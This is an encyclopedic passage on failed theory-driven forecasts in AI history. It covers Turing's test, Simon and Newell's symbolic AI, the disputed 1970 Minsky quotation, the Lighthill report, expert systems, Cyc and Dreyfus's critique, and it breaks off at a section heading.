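# Failed theory-driven predictions in the history of AI research

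## How a theory of intelligence becomes a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that require intelligence when people do them. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Its researchers soon began to forecast how quickly machines would match people, and philosophers responded with lists of things that no machine would ever do. Many forecasts on both sides were wrong. This record still matters because several prominent arguments that advanced AI is dangerous are also based on theory. They use an idealised model of an agent, or of a training process, to derive how real systems will behave. It is fair to ask whether the older failures count against these arguments.

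A theory-driven prediction is a forecast about AI derived from a claim about what intelligence is or requires. The main alternative, trend extrapolation, extends a measured series, such as computing power or scores on a standard test, without any claim about how minds work.

### Theory, linking assumption, forecast

In an invented example, a psychologist in 1960 believes that people recognise a face by the distances between its features. Computers measure distances faster and more exactly than people do, so the psychologist predicts that by 1970 a computer will pick a suspect out of a crowd better than any police officer can.

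The theory is the claim about how people recognise faces, and the forecast is the sentence about 1970. The forecast follows from the theory only with a premise that the psychologist never states, which is that a computer can find the eyes and nose in a photograph in order to measure the distance between them. A premise like this, which connects a theory to real machines, is the linking assumption.

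If no such machine exists by 1970, the theory may be wrong, and people may recognise faces in some other way. The theory may instead be right but the linking assumption false, because finding the corner of an eye in a badly lit photograph is the hard part. Or both may be sound, and the work may take thirty years longer than the psychologist guessed. The date is missed in all three cases, so the miss is weak evidence about the theory until someone finds out which part of the reasoning failed. A forecast that comes true is also weak evidence, because a machine could have recognised faces in 1970 by comparing patches of light and dark even if the theory was false.

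Alan Turing's 1950 forecast also combined a theory with a linking assumption. Turing, the British mathematician, proposed a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden human being and tries to tell which is which. He expected machines to do well at it by the year 2000 and, unusually, he gave the calculation behind his forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks restates it in modern units as a computer with 128 megabytes of memory and sixty programmers working for fifty years. Brooks calls that total of 3,000 programmer-years tiny by the standards of many software systems today. The theory was that a digital computer can do whatever a mind does in conversation. The linking assumption was that machines lacked only memory and programming hours, in roughly those amounts. Ordinary home computers had enough memory by 2000, but machines still could not converse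 as Turing expected, so the error was in the estimate of what else a talking machine would need.

### Programs that people write and programs that learn

AI researchers have built their machines in two main ways, and a linking assumption that holds for one may be false of the other.

Symbolic AI is the programme of building intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and search. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute from 1966 to 1972, is a good example. The robot worked in half a dozen rooms containing large painted blocks (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017). Its software used rules that researchers wrote by hand, and stored the state of the rooms as logical statements. `inroom(o1, r2)` meant that object 1 was in room 2, and `doorstatus(d1, open)` meant that door 1 was open. A planning program called STRIPS took a goal in the same notation and compared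 it with the current statements. It looked for an action that would reduce the difference, worked out what had to be true before the robot could take that action, and continued until it had a chain of actions leading from the current state to the goal. Another layer of software monitored the plan as the robot carried it out and planned again when something went wrong.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total. The connection strengths are the network's parameters, and they are set by training rather than by a programmer. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would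 have reduced the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text, and now usually train further on people's feedback and on tasks such as writing code. Scaling means improving neural networks by adding parameters, data and computing power. Today's strongest AI systems are very large-scale language models, and most of the famous forecasts about AI were made before any of them existed.

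### Four kinds of prediction

Turing's forecast had a date, but many do not. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count as a prediction any statement about future AI that events could prove false. Their reasoning is that a prediction narrows what one should expect to see. The law of conservation of energy is in that sense a prediction about every perpetual-motion machine that anyone will ever build. They sort predictions about AI into four kinds:

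- Timelines and outcomes, such as the forecast that a machine will pass Turing's test by 2000. The calendar is enough to check these.
- Scenarios, which are conditional. If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. Until somebody builds one, nobody can check the claim directly.
- Plans, which are claims that a certain course of action will succeed, for example that people can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. A failed attempt counts against a plan, though its supporters can always blame the execution.
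- General claims about AI or about some approach to it, which the paper labels "issues and metastatements". One of its examples is the claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge itself. Another is that AIs of almost any design will show certain dangerous behaviours.

Theory-driven predictions occur in all four groups, but they belong most naturally in the last. Two kinds of general claim recur often. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system of a precisely defined kind can do a precisely defined task. A necessity claim is a looser claim that a machine cannot do one thing without first having another, such as the argument that no program will translate well without general knowledge of the world.

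### Getting a testable claim out of a philosophical argument

Philosophers of AI often argue without forecasting anything, and Armstrong and colleagues propose a procedure for deriving testable claims from such arguments. The analyst first looks for a statement that events could refute. If there is none, the analyst identifies the intuition that makes the argument persuasive and states the most reasonable testable claim that follows from it. The philosopher may not accept this claim as their own. The aim is to avoid overstating the claims of arguments one dislikes or understating those of arguments one favours.

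Armstrong and colleagues try this on the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued around 1960 from a theorem of Kurt Gödel. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas said that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind. This conclusion is strong, but it doesn't limit what a machine might do in practice. Armstrong and colleagues extract a much weaker claim: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". They also identify the linking assumption, which is that a real program on a real computer resembles a perfect reasoner, one that instantly proves everything provable in its system, more than it resembles a fallible human being. Disagreements about Lucas's argument are often about this assumption.

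Sometimes a theoretical result yields almost no predictions about AI. The "No Free Lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready imply, roughly, that no problem-solving method beats all others across every possible problem. Bruce Edmonds used them to show that there can be no universal intelligence. His result is compatible with a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, even though it seems to rule out AI altogether.

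The hardest test of the method is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment of 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a locked room and following written instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, so well that people outside took the replies for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle would still understand no Chinese, and he concluded that a computer running the same instructions would understand none either. He allowed that the machine might behave exactly like a person, which seems to leave nothing to test. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract three claims:

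- Progress in explaining how symbols come to have meaning may help people design better AI.
- Symbolic AI will not succeed, because its builders credit simple symbol-shuffling programs with understanding that the programs lack.
- A project that uses brain-like components has better odds, other things equal, than one that copies the mind's functions on a standard computer.

In 2014 they judged the first two correct and the third too early to call.

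This calls for caution because they extracted the claim about symbolic AI decades after that programme had declined, when it was easy to find a prophecy in an old text. The claim about brain-like components also depends on a premise they added themselves, that understanding is harder to simulate in a machine that has none. Even with that premise, the claim is hard to score, because the systems that came to dominate are neural networks, which borrow their layout loosely from the brain but run on ordinary digital chips. An admirer of Searle could count that as a hit or a miss.

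### Four verdicts, and two ways to be wrong

A forecast is false if events have contradicted it. It is right but late if what it predicted happened after the date it gave. It is unsettled if people know what would decide the question but that has not happened yet. It is too vague to score if people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it came true.

Turing's forecast about his test was right but late. Language models now hold typed conversations that people cannot reliably tell from human ones, and the title of *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes the test as already passed. In the paper that proposed the test, Turing also forecast that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* interprets this as Turing's way of giving his real opinion, that computers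 can think. This second forecast seems too vague to score. People say that a computer is "thinking" whenever it is slow, and some say it of language models and mean it, while others object at once.

Anyone grading a forecast has some choice about how late it can come true and still count as correct. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to grade 172 statements about the year 2009 from a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and told them to accept a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Even with the two extra years, the volunteers could not classify the statement in 58 of 531 gradings (11 per cent).

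Predictions of the form "X by 1970" and "X is impossible" fail in different ways. A dated forecast fails when the date passes without X, and it can miss by a little or a lot. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the champion, but thirty years after his deadline. Such an error often comes from a wrong guess about difficulty, and the theory behind the guess may survive it. A claim of impossibility has no deadline. Each year without the machine seems to confirm the claim, although those years would look the same if the machine were merely hard to build. Once somebody builds it, the claim is false. Its defenders cannot blame a bad estimate of the time needed, so either the theory was wrong or it never applied to that machine.

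Optimists and pessimists can both make forecasts that are hard to refute. One way for an optimist to do this is to leave out the date. Muehlhauser (2016), who reread early forecasts in their original context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1961 panel at which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, offered bets on what an IBM computer would eventually do. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, and remarked that people like predictions that nobody can prove false in advance. A pessimist can instead redefine the ability that machines are supposed to lack. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) wrote that most people believe computers will never *really* think, "Not now or ever", while agreeing that computers already do many things that would take thought in a person. No machine can refute that belief once "really" thinking is no longer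 defined by anything a machine does.

Whether a prediction that machines will never do something was wrong also depends on which machines it covers. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus repeatedly called things impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser finds passages that limit this claim to digital computers programmed with the symbolic methods of the day, and he judges the critique largely correct. Armstrong and colleagues also admire the report, but they take it to mean that progress on digital machines was near its limit, and they judge Dreyfus wrong about that.

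### A forecast that Minsky said he never made

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a feature on the robot Shakey. It quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. The forecast put its arrival between 1973 and 1978, but no such machine appeared. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, lists the forecast as closed, with 1978 as the due date. Armstrong and colleagues cite the article as their example of people who thought AI was just around the corner. Minsky denied the quotation, but neither source mentions this.

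Minsky's denial deserves weight because it came before the forecast had failed. According to the histories of AI by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, both of which Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky protested when he saw the article in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". The rebuttal is missing, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy.

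Other details in Darrach's article make his account harder to trust. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described following Shakey down a corridor at about four miles an hour while it looked into one room after another, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that the team was changing computer systems during the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also wrote that the robot, with the right devices, could travel about the moon for months, but Edward Feigenbaum later doubted, in the article by Kuipers and colleagues, that it had covered even a kilometre in its working life.

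So the three-to-eight-year figure should not be attributed to Minsky. But he was not a cautious forecaster either. In a 1967 book, he undisputedly wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The wording of other forecasts has also changed in retelling. *Life* quoted Minsky as saying that if we are lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". American Heritage (2001) attaches a different line to the 1967 forecast, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". Brooks reports Turing's forecast as a 70 per cent chance that the machine fools a person, while Armstrong and colleagues give 30 per cent. The lower figure is right, because Turing predicted that the questioner would identify the machine correctly at most 70 per cent of the time. Scoring the forecast from Brooks's version would require machines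 to fool people more than twice as often as Turing's standard did.

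## Symbolic AI and the promise of general intelligence within a generation

Simon's chess forecast and Minsky's claim that AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation both came out of symbolic AI when its programs had only just begun to work. Simon, an economist and psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had the more explicit theory. He developed it with Allen Newell, who had left graduate study in mathematics for the RAND Corporation, and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw. The three published their theory, programs and forecasts within a few years of one another, so readers can see where the reasoning failed.

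### Thinking as the manipulation of symbols

The theory was that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, guided by heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually lead somewhere useful but do not guarantee a solution. Newell and colleagues (1958) argued that human problem solving consists of familiar steps, such as searching for possible solutions and judging partial ones. Each step is a combination of simple operations on information, they argued, and a machine can carry out such operations, so it can solve problems. They supported this with a working program, the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in symbolic logic and used heuristics to choose its steps. It found its first proof on 9 August 1956, according to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992).

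The best-known statement of the theory came two decades later, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), a prize lecture published in 1976. The lecture defined a "physical symbol system" as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression stands for an object if the machine can use it to affect the object, or to behave in a way that depends on the object. Shakey's `inroom(o1, r2)` is an expression in this sense, because the robot's next move depended on it.

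Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that people can organise any large enough physical symbol system so that it shows general intelligence. They took general intelligence to have the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

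They called the hypothesis an empirical generalisation, acknowledged that it could be false, and cited three sources of support: programs that did tasks requiring intelligence, computer models that matched how people solve problems, and the absence of any rival theory as precise as a program.

The hypothesis is that people can organise a symbol system to be intelligent. It does not specify how much work this would take, so someone who fully accepted it could expect human-level AI in ten years or in a thousand. A forecast for 1967 also needs the assumption that the programs of 1957 already had roughly the right organisation and lacked only size and speed.

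### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon began in 1957, was the program that best supported this assumption. The Logic Theorist could only do logic, but GPS separated its problem-solving method from the description of any particular problem, so the same method could work on many problems. Newell and Simon took much of the method from people they had asked to think aloud while working on logic exercises.

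The method, means-ends analysis, is to compare the present state with the goal and choose an action that reduces the difference. If something prevents that action, the obstacle is treated as a new problem and solved in the same way. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs sit on peg A in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move them all to peg C, using peg B as a spare, moving one disc at a time and never putting a disc on a smaller one.

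1. The program compares the present state with the goal. All three discs are on the wrong peg. It starts with the most important difference, the position of the large disc.
2. It chooses the action that would remove this difference, moving the large disc from A to C. The two smaller discs are in the way.
3. Its new problem is to get the small and medium discs onto B. The medium disc matters more, so it chooses to move that from A to B. The small disc is in the way.
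4. Its new problem is to get the small disc out of the way, onto C. Nothing prevents this, so it makes the move.
5. It returns to the problems that it had put aside. The medium disc goes to B, the small disc goes on top of it, and the large disc goes to C.
6. It compares again. The medium disc is now the most important difference and the small disc is on top of it, so the small disc goes to A, the medium disc to C, and the small disc to C.

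The solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible. The program reached it without listing the 27 legal arrangements of the discs on the pegs. Laird and Rosenbloom describe the same reasoning in a traveller who wants to get from Pittsburgh to an office in California. The main difference between the traveller's situation and the goal is a distance of over 2,000 miles, which calls for an aeroplane. The traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and getting a ticket become smaller problems. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, was a later program of the same kind.

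Before GPS could start, its programmers had to decide what counted as a state, which actions existed, which differences mattered most and which actions removed them. This takes a few lines for the three-disc Tower of Hanoi. For a journey, someone must first recognise that tickets and money matter and that the colour of the taxi does not. Laird and Rosenbloom list this dependence on programmers among the program's weaknesses and add that GPS never directly addressed how to choose what to include. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent more and more of his later career on the limitations that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of mind.

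### Four forecasts for 1967

In November 1957, before GPS had solved anything, Simon gave a talk he had written with Newell to an audience of operations researchers. He said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He then made four forecasts for the next ten years. Dreyfus (1965) quoted them in full to attack them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND report that made his name as a critic of AI.

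- *A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it.* This came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.
- *A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.* Nothing of the kind had happened by 1967. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but people had supplied the conjecture. AI systems now prove important new theorems, so this forecast too was right but late, by about thirty years or more depending on what counts as important.
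- *A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.* Simon thought this had almost happened already. He mentioned a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina, and said that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. In the 1990s, listeners at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. The forecast is hard to date because Simon did not say which critics, or how many, had to agree.
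- *Psychologists will write most of their theories as computer programs, or as descriptions in words of what such programs are like.* In 1975 Newell and Simon themselves claimed dominance for symbol-manipulation models only in certain areas of psychology, such as problem solving and long-term memory. As a claim about most theories written as programs, the forecast was false. The second half is too vague to score. Newell and Simon remarked in the same lecture that rival theories were loose enough for a reader to restate them in terms of information processing, and a reader willing to do that could count almost any theory as a success for the forecast.

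None of the four predictions clearly came true on time. The forecasters' reason for expecting them to was a linking assumption that Newell, Shaw and Simon stated openly in 1958. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from the capacities of programs that already existed. Their own chess program was a poor basis for that extrapolation. Dreyfus reports that it lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

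Simon never gave the forecasts up. In 1998, when the philosopher William Rapaport emailed to ask where he had published the one about chess, Simon called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He had a point about the direction of events, since many educated people in 1957 would have said that a machine could never do any of these things. But he had predicted that each would happen "within ten years", and he was wrong about the timing.

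### Any work that a man can do

Simon made his other famous forecast in 1960, writing that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. The sentence comes from a discussion of comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does best to specialise in the work at which it is relatively strongest, even when one party is better at everything. Simon expected people to keep doing jobs in rough and unpredictable surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem solving and face-to-face services.

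The context makes Simon's forecast less bold, but perhaps not by as much as Muehlhauser suggests. It shows that Simon did not expect mass unemployment by 1980. But comparative advantage can keep people employed even if machines can do every job, and Simon himself distinguished what machines would be able to do from what people would still be employed to do. He thought machines would be technologically capable of any work, but that people would keep some of it for economic reasons. The technological claim was false in 1980. His list of the jobs that would be hardest to automate has proved much more accurate.

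In 1967 Minsky made a similarly broad forecast, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997, when a computer could beat Kasparov at chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation. In 1961 Minsky had said more cautiously that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016.

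Muehlhauser collected several predictions by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the century ended. By 1970 his date for it was 1994, give or take ten years, but all of these dates passed without such a machine.

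Good's reasoning in 1962 was based on evolution and did not depend on symbols. Human beings took only a million years to evolve, out of billions of years of evolution, so he supposed that the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and the baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. This assumes that the difficulty of engineering a capacity is proportional to the time it took to evolve. Good had no way to test this assumption, and his exact cost figure makes the estimate look more precise than its premises justify.

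Simon, Minsky and Good were more optimistic than most of their field. Muehlhauser also cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. In that survey, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take longer than fifty. There is no earlier survey, so more researchers may have been optimistic in the 1950s. But histories that quote only the boldest forecasts make the field look more confident than it was, at least by 1972.

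### The cost of search

Knowing that a method is sufficient in principle doesn't tell us how much computation it needs. A program that plays chess by looking ahead has to consider its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. If each position has *B* possible moves and the program looks *D* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), it has to examine *B* to the power *D* positions at the deepest level.

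A typical chess position allows about 35 moves. Two half-moves ahead there are 35 × 35, or 1,225, positions. Ten half-moves ahead, or five turns for each player, there are 35 to the power 10, or about 2.8 million billion. A machine that examined a thousand positions a second, far more than any chess program of the 1950s could manage, would need about 87,000 years to choose one move. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 87 years, and in a fixed time it could look not quite two half-moves further ahead than the slower one. This growth, called the combinatorial explosion, explains why a program that was impressive on a small puzzle could be hopeless on a slightly larger one.

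Programmers can shrink the search tree. From about 1958, chess programs used alpha-beta pruning, which skips the remaining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than an alternative already found. This never changes the final choice of move. In the best case it reduces the 2.8 million billion positions to about 105 million, but the number still grows exponentially with depth. A program can reduce the number much further by examining only a few promising moves in each position. With three moves instead of 35, looking ten half-moves ahead produces only 59,049 positions. But the program then needs a way to pick those three moves, and if it picks wrongly it will miss the winning sacrifice.

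By 1975 Newell and Simon had accepted most of this. They wrote that selective search usually postpones the combinatorial explosion rather than preventing it. They also noted that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, because a master recognises about 50,000 patterns and knows how to respond to each. They concluded that any program matching human experts would probably need a very large store of knowledge. The 1957 forecasts had not allowed for the work of building one.

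They also thought that sheer speed was a much less promising route to good chess than it had once seemed. Deep Blue nevertheless won its 1997 match through speed, although experts had also hand-tuned how it evaluated positions. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, fast enough to get through the best case of 105 million in about half a second. Chess was unusually well suited to this approach because its rules specify every legal move and define exactly what counts as a win. Faster computers cannot supply such a list of moves for problems that lack one, such as settling a quarrel between neighbours.

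### Lighthill's report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, for his view of AI research. He spent two months reading about the field and writing to people in it. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill, a mathematician, divided the field into three parts. He found respectable, if disappointing, progress in two of them, practical automation and computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much harsher about the third, which was supposed to connect the other two. He called it building robots, and it included programs for general problem solving. He singled out one general cause of disappointment, the failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. Programs worked, he wrote, "when and only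 when" their makers had supplied substantial human knowledge about the particular problem. The best chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, and he attributed most of that to the people who had designed their method of scoring positions.

This diagnosis agrees closely with what Newell and Simon wrote about knowledge three years later. They saw the need for knowledge as the next research problem, whereas Lighthill saw it as a reason to think that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

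Scientists whom Lighthill considered able and respected had told him in letters that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill himself predicted that over the next 25 years AI would split up, with its successful parts joining engineering on one side and psychology and neurobiology on the other. He also reported that those who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to use a large body of knowledge, in the twentieth century. He was right about this, and his correspondents were wrong. He was less accurate about particular tasks. He described the recognition of handwritten characters as "completely out of reach", but by the mid-1990s neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques.

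The replies to Lighthill mostly defended the research he had condemned. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, answered that the work in Lighthill's middle category was basic research with its own aim, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill named many researchers but cited no specific papers. These complaints are reasonable, but they don't answer Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion. British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

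### Writing the knowledge in by hand

Programs seemed to work only when people gave them knowledge, so during the 1970s many researchers stopped trying to build general problem solvers and turned to expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one subject as a large set of if-then rules. The form of the rules came from Newell and Simon's studies of people thinking aloud. Newell lectured on such rules at Stanford in 1967, and Laird and Rosenbloom report that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum, who were in the audience, adopted them for DENDRAL, a program that inferred a molecule's structure from the output of a mass spectrometer. Lighthill had praised DENDRAL as an excellent example of what detailed knowledge could do.

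The first big commercial success was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' computer orders and filled in missing parts. A typical rule might add a controller if an order included a disk drive but no free socket to plug it into. By 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had about 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, according to a textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

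Muehlhauser thinks the excitement about expert systems was mainly about useful products in narrow fields, so the boom should not count as another failed promise of general intelligence. He knows of only three forecasts of anything like human-level AI that individuals published between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on trends in computing power. Senior researchers also warned of disappointment. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott used the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse he feared. The market shrank at the end of the decade, after companies found that the systems failed on cases slightly outside their rules and that specialists had to keep rewriting the rules as products and procedures changed.

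Newell's group ran into this difficulty early. In 1975 they set out to build systems with tens of thousands of rules, but by the following year they had decided that nobody could write that many by hand and that a program would have to learn its rules from instructions. None of the programs they built could take general instructions, and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure", although R1 grew out of it.

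In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The machines were to use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions quickly from stored knowledge, and people were to be able to talk to them in ordinary language. The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million. Its engineers built working parallel machines, and the government then gave the software away. But the project did not produce an intelligent computer by its deadline, and by then cheap general-purpose machines had removed most of the advantage of special hardware. The linking assumption was that fast inference was what AI lacked. Faster inference lets a program search only a few steps further before the combinatorial explosion makes the search impractical, and it does not supply the knowledge the program needs.

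The United States responded to the Japanese plan with a research consortium called MCC, where Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984. Lenat blamed the failures of expert systems on their lack of common sense. A medical program might have hundreds of rules about infections but no rule that a dead patient does not need treatment. His team set out to write down, in a logical language, the everyday facts that are too obvious to appear in an encyclopaedia. He expected this to take about ten years, after which Cyc would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

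The hand-coding of Cyc's knowledge continued for decades, took well over a thousand person-years and produced tens of millions of statements. Cyc found paying customers in business and government, but it never became able to learn mainly by reading instead of through hand-coding. It failed as a ten-year plan. Its supporters can still argue that the idea was sound and the effort too small, but supporters of any unfinished plan can say the same. That defence has become harder to make since language models learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it down as rules.

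### Dreyfus on skill

Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that nobody could write this kind of knowledge down as rules, because human skill does not consist in following rules at all. His report began as a talk at RAND, where Newell had done much of his early work.

Dreyfus's best evidence came from Newell and Simon's own records. They had published the words of a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that one of the opponent's rooks was undefended and then worked through possible ways to attack it. Dreyfus accepted that the second step was a search like a computer's, and called it "counting out". But he asked how the player had noticed the rook without checking each piece in turn, and why, if a fast unconscious search had found it, the player then switched to a slow conscious one. He concluded that the player had "zeroed in" on the rook through a vague awareness of the whole board, and that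 programs had nothing like this. He also found that in one comparison between GPS and a person solving the same logic problem, the person went back and corrected an earlier step. Newell and Simon had admitted that the program had no mechanism for doing this.

He then argued that the difficulty became worse outside games. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, past results and jockey, but it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Nobody can list every fact that might be relevant, and a program that checked each one would never finish. Language has a similar problem. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on their own context, so a program that must determine each meaning exactly before using it cannot start.

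Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each:

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Mazes by trial and error, word-for-word translation | Success | Success |
| Simple formal systems | Draughts, noughts and crosses, basic logic | Success | Success |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Success only to a small extent | Programs beat leading players at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016 |
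| Informal activities | Ordinary language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | No success on digital computers | Little success for decades, then neural networks on digital computers |

His table was a good guide to the following thirty years. It explained why programs that did well on logic puzzles failed at translation, and why early success in one area was such weak evidence of success in another. Armstrong and colleagues judge in *AI prediction case study 2* that he was often right for the right reasons. They find this striking because he was a philosopher with no background in AI, whom the experts of 1965 had some reason to ignore. They also note that he did not foresee that researchers would invent new methods for the problems he described.

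Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, wrote the harshest reply at the time, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how a program could do something as proof that no program could. He also found Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess completely muddled. Papert was right about chess. Dreyfus had written that there would always be games of chess that people could win and machines could not, because any program that trims its search will sometimes discard the winning line. Any such program will sometimes do this, but people overlook winning lines too, and a machine only has to overlook fewer than they do to play better.

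Dreyfus's larger error concerned digital computers themselves. Muehlhauser charitably reads him as criticising only digital computers programmed with symbolic methods, which fits much of the argument but not the conclusions. The report's summary says that real progress on language and on games like chess must wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain is the only example. Near the end, Dreyfus says that nothing can be done for now that leads directly to intelligent machines, and that the long-term hope is non-digital machines.

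To get from his theory of skill to this conclusion, Dreyfus assumed that a digital computer can only work with explicit, separate facts of the kind a programmer writes down. He saw part of the objection to this assumption, and granted that a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain by solving the equations that describe it. But he replied that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. He did not consider that a digital computer might imitate the general style of a brain without copying one in detail, although he quoted a suggestion in this direction by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had imagined a computer in which no single component does a simple, easily described job. Both men thought this would require a new kind of machine, but it turned out to be possible in software.

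A later essay by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describes two rival camps in early AI. One manipulated symbols, and the other simulated networks of neurons and treated learning as central to intelligence. Language models, which run on digital chips, descend from the second camp. They also avoid Dreyfus's circle of words and contexts, because they do not have to settle the meaning of any word first. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts these lists over many rounds, each time using the lists for the surrounding words.

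## Claims that one ability requires another: chess, translation and arithmetic

Dreyfus thought that no machine could play chess really well without something like a human player's awareness of the whole board. Others made similar necessity claims about translation, common sense and arithmetic. Each argument has the same form: task X needs ability Y, machines lack Y and have no way to get it, so machines will not do X.

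If a machine then does X, at least one premise was false. The machine may have done X without Y, in which case the theory of what X requires was wrong. Or it may have acquired Y in a way nobody expected, in which case the theory may be right and the mistake was about machines. It can be hard to tell which happened, because people who claim that X requires Y often have no test for Y except X itself.

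### A chess champion that would rather discuss poetry

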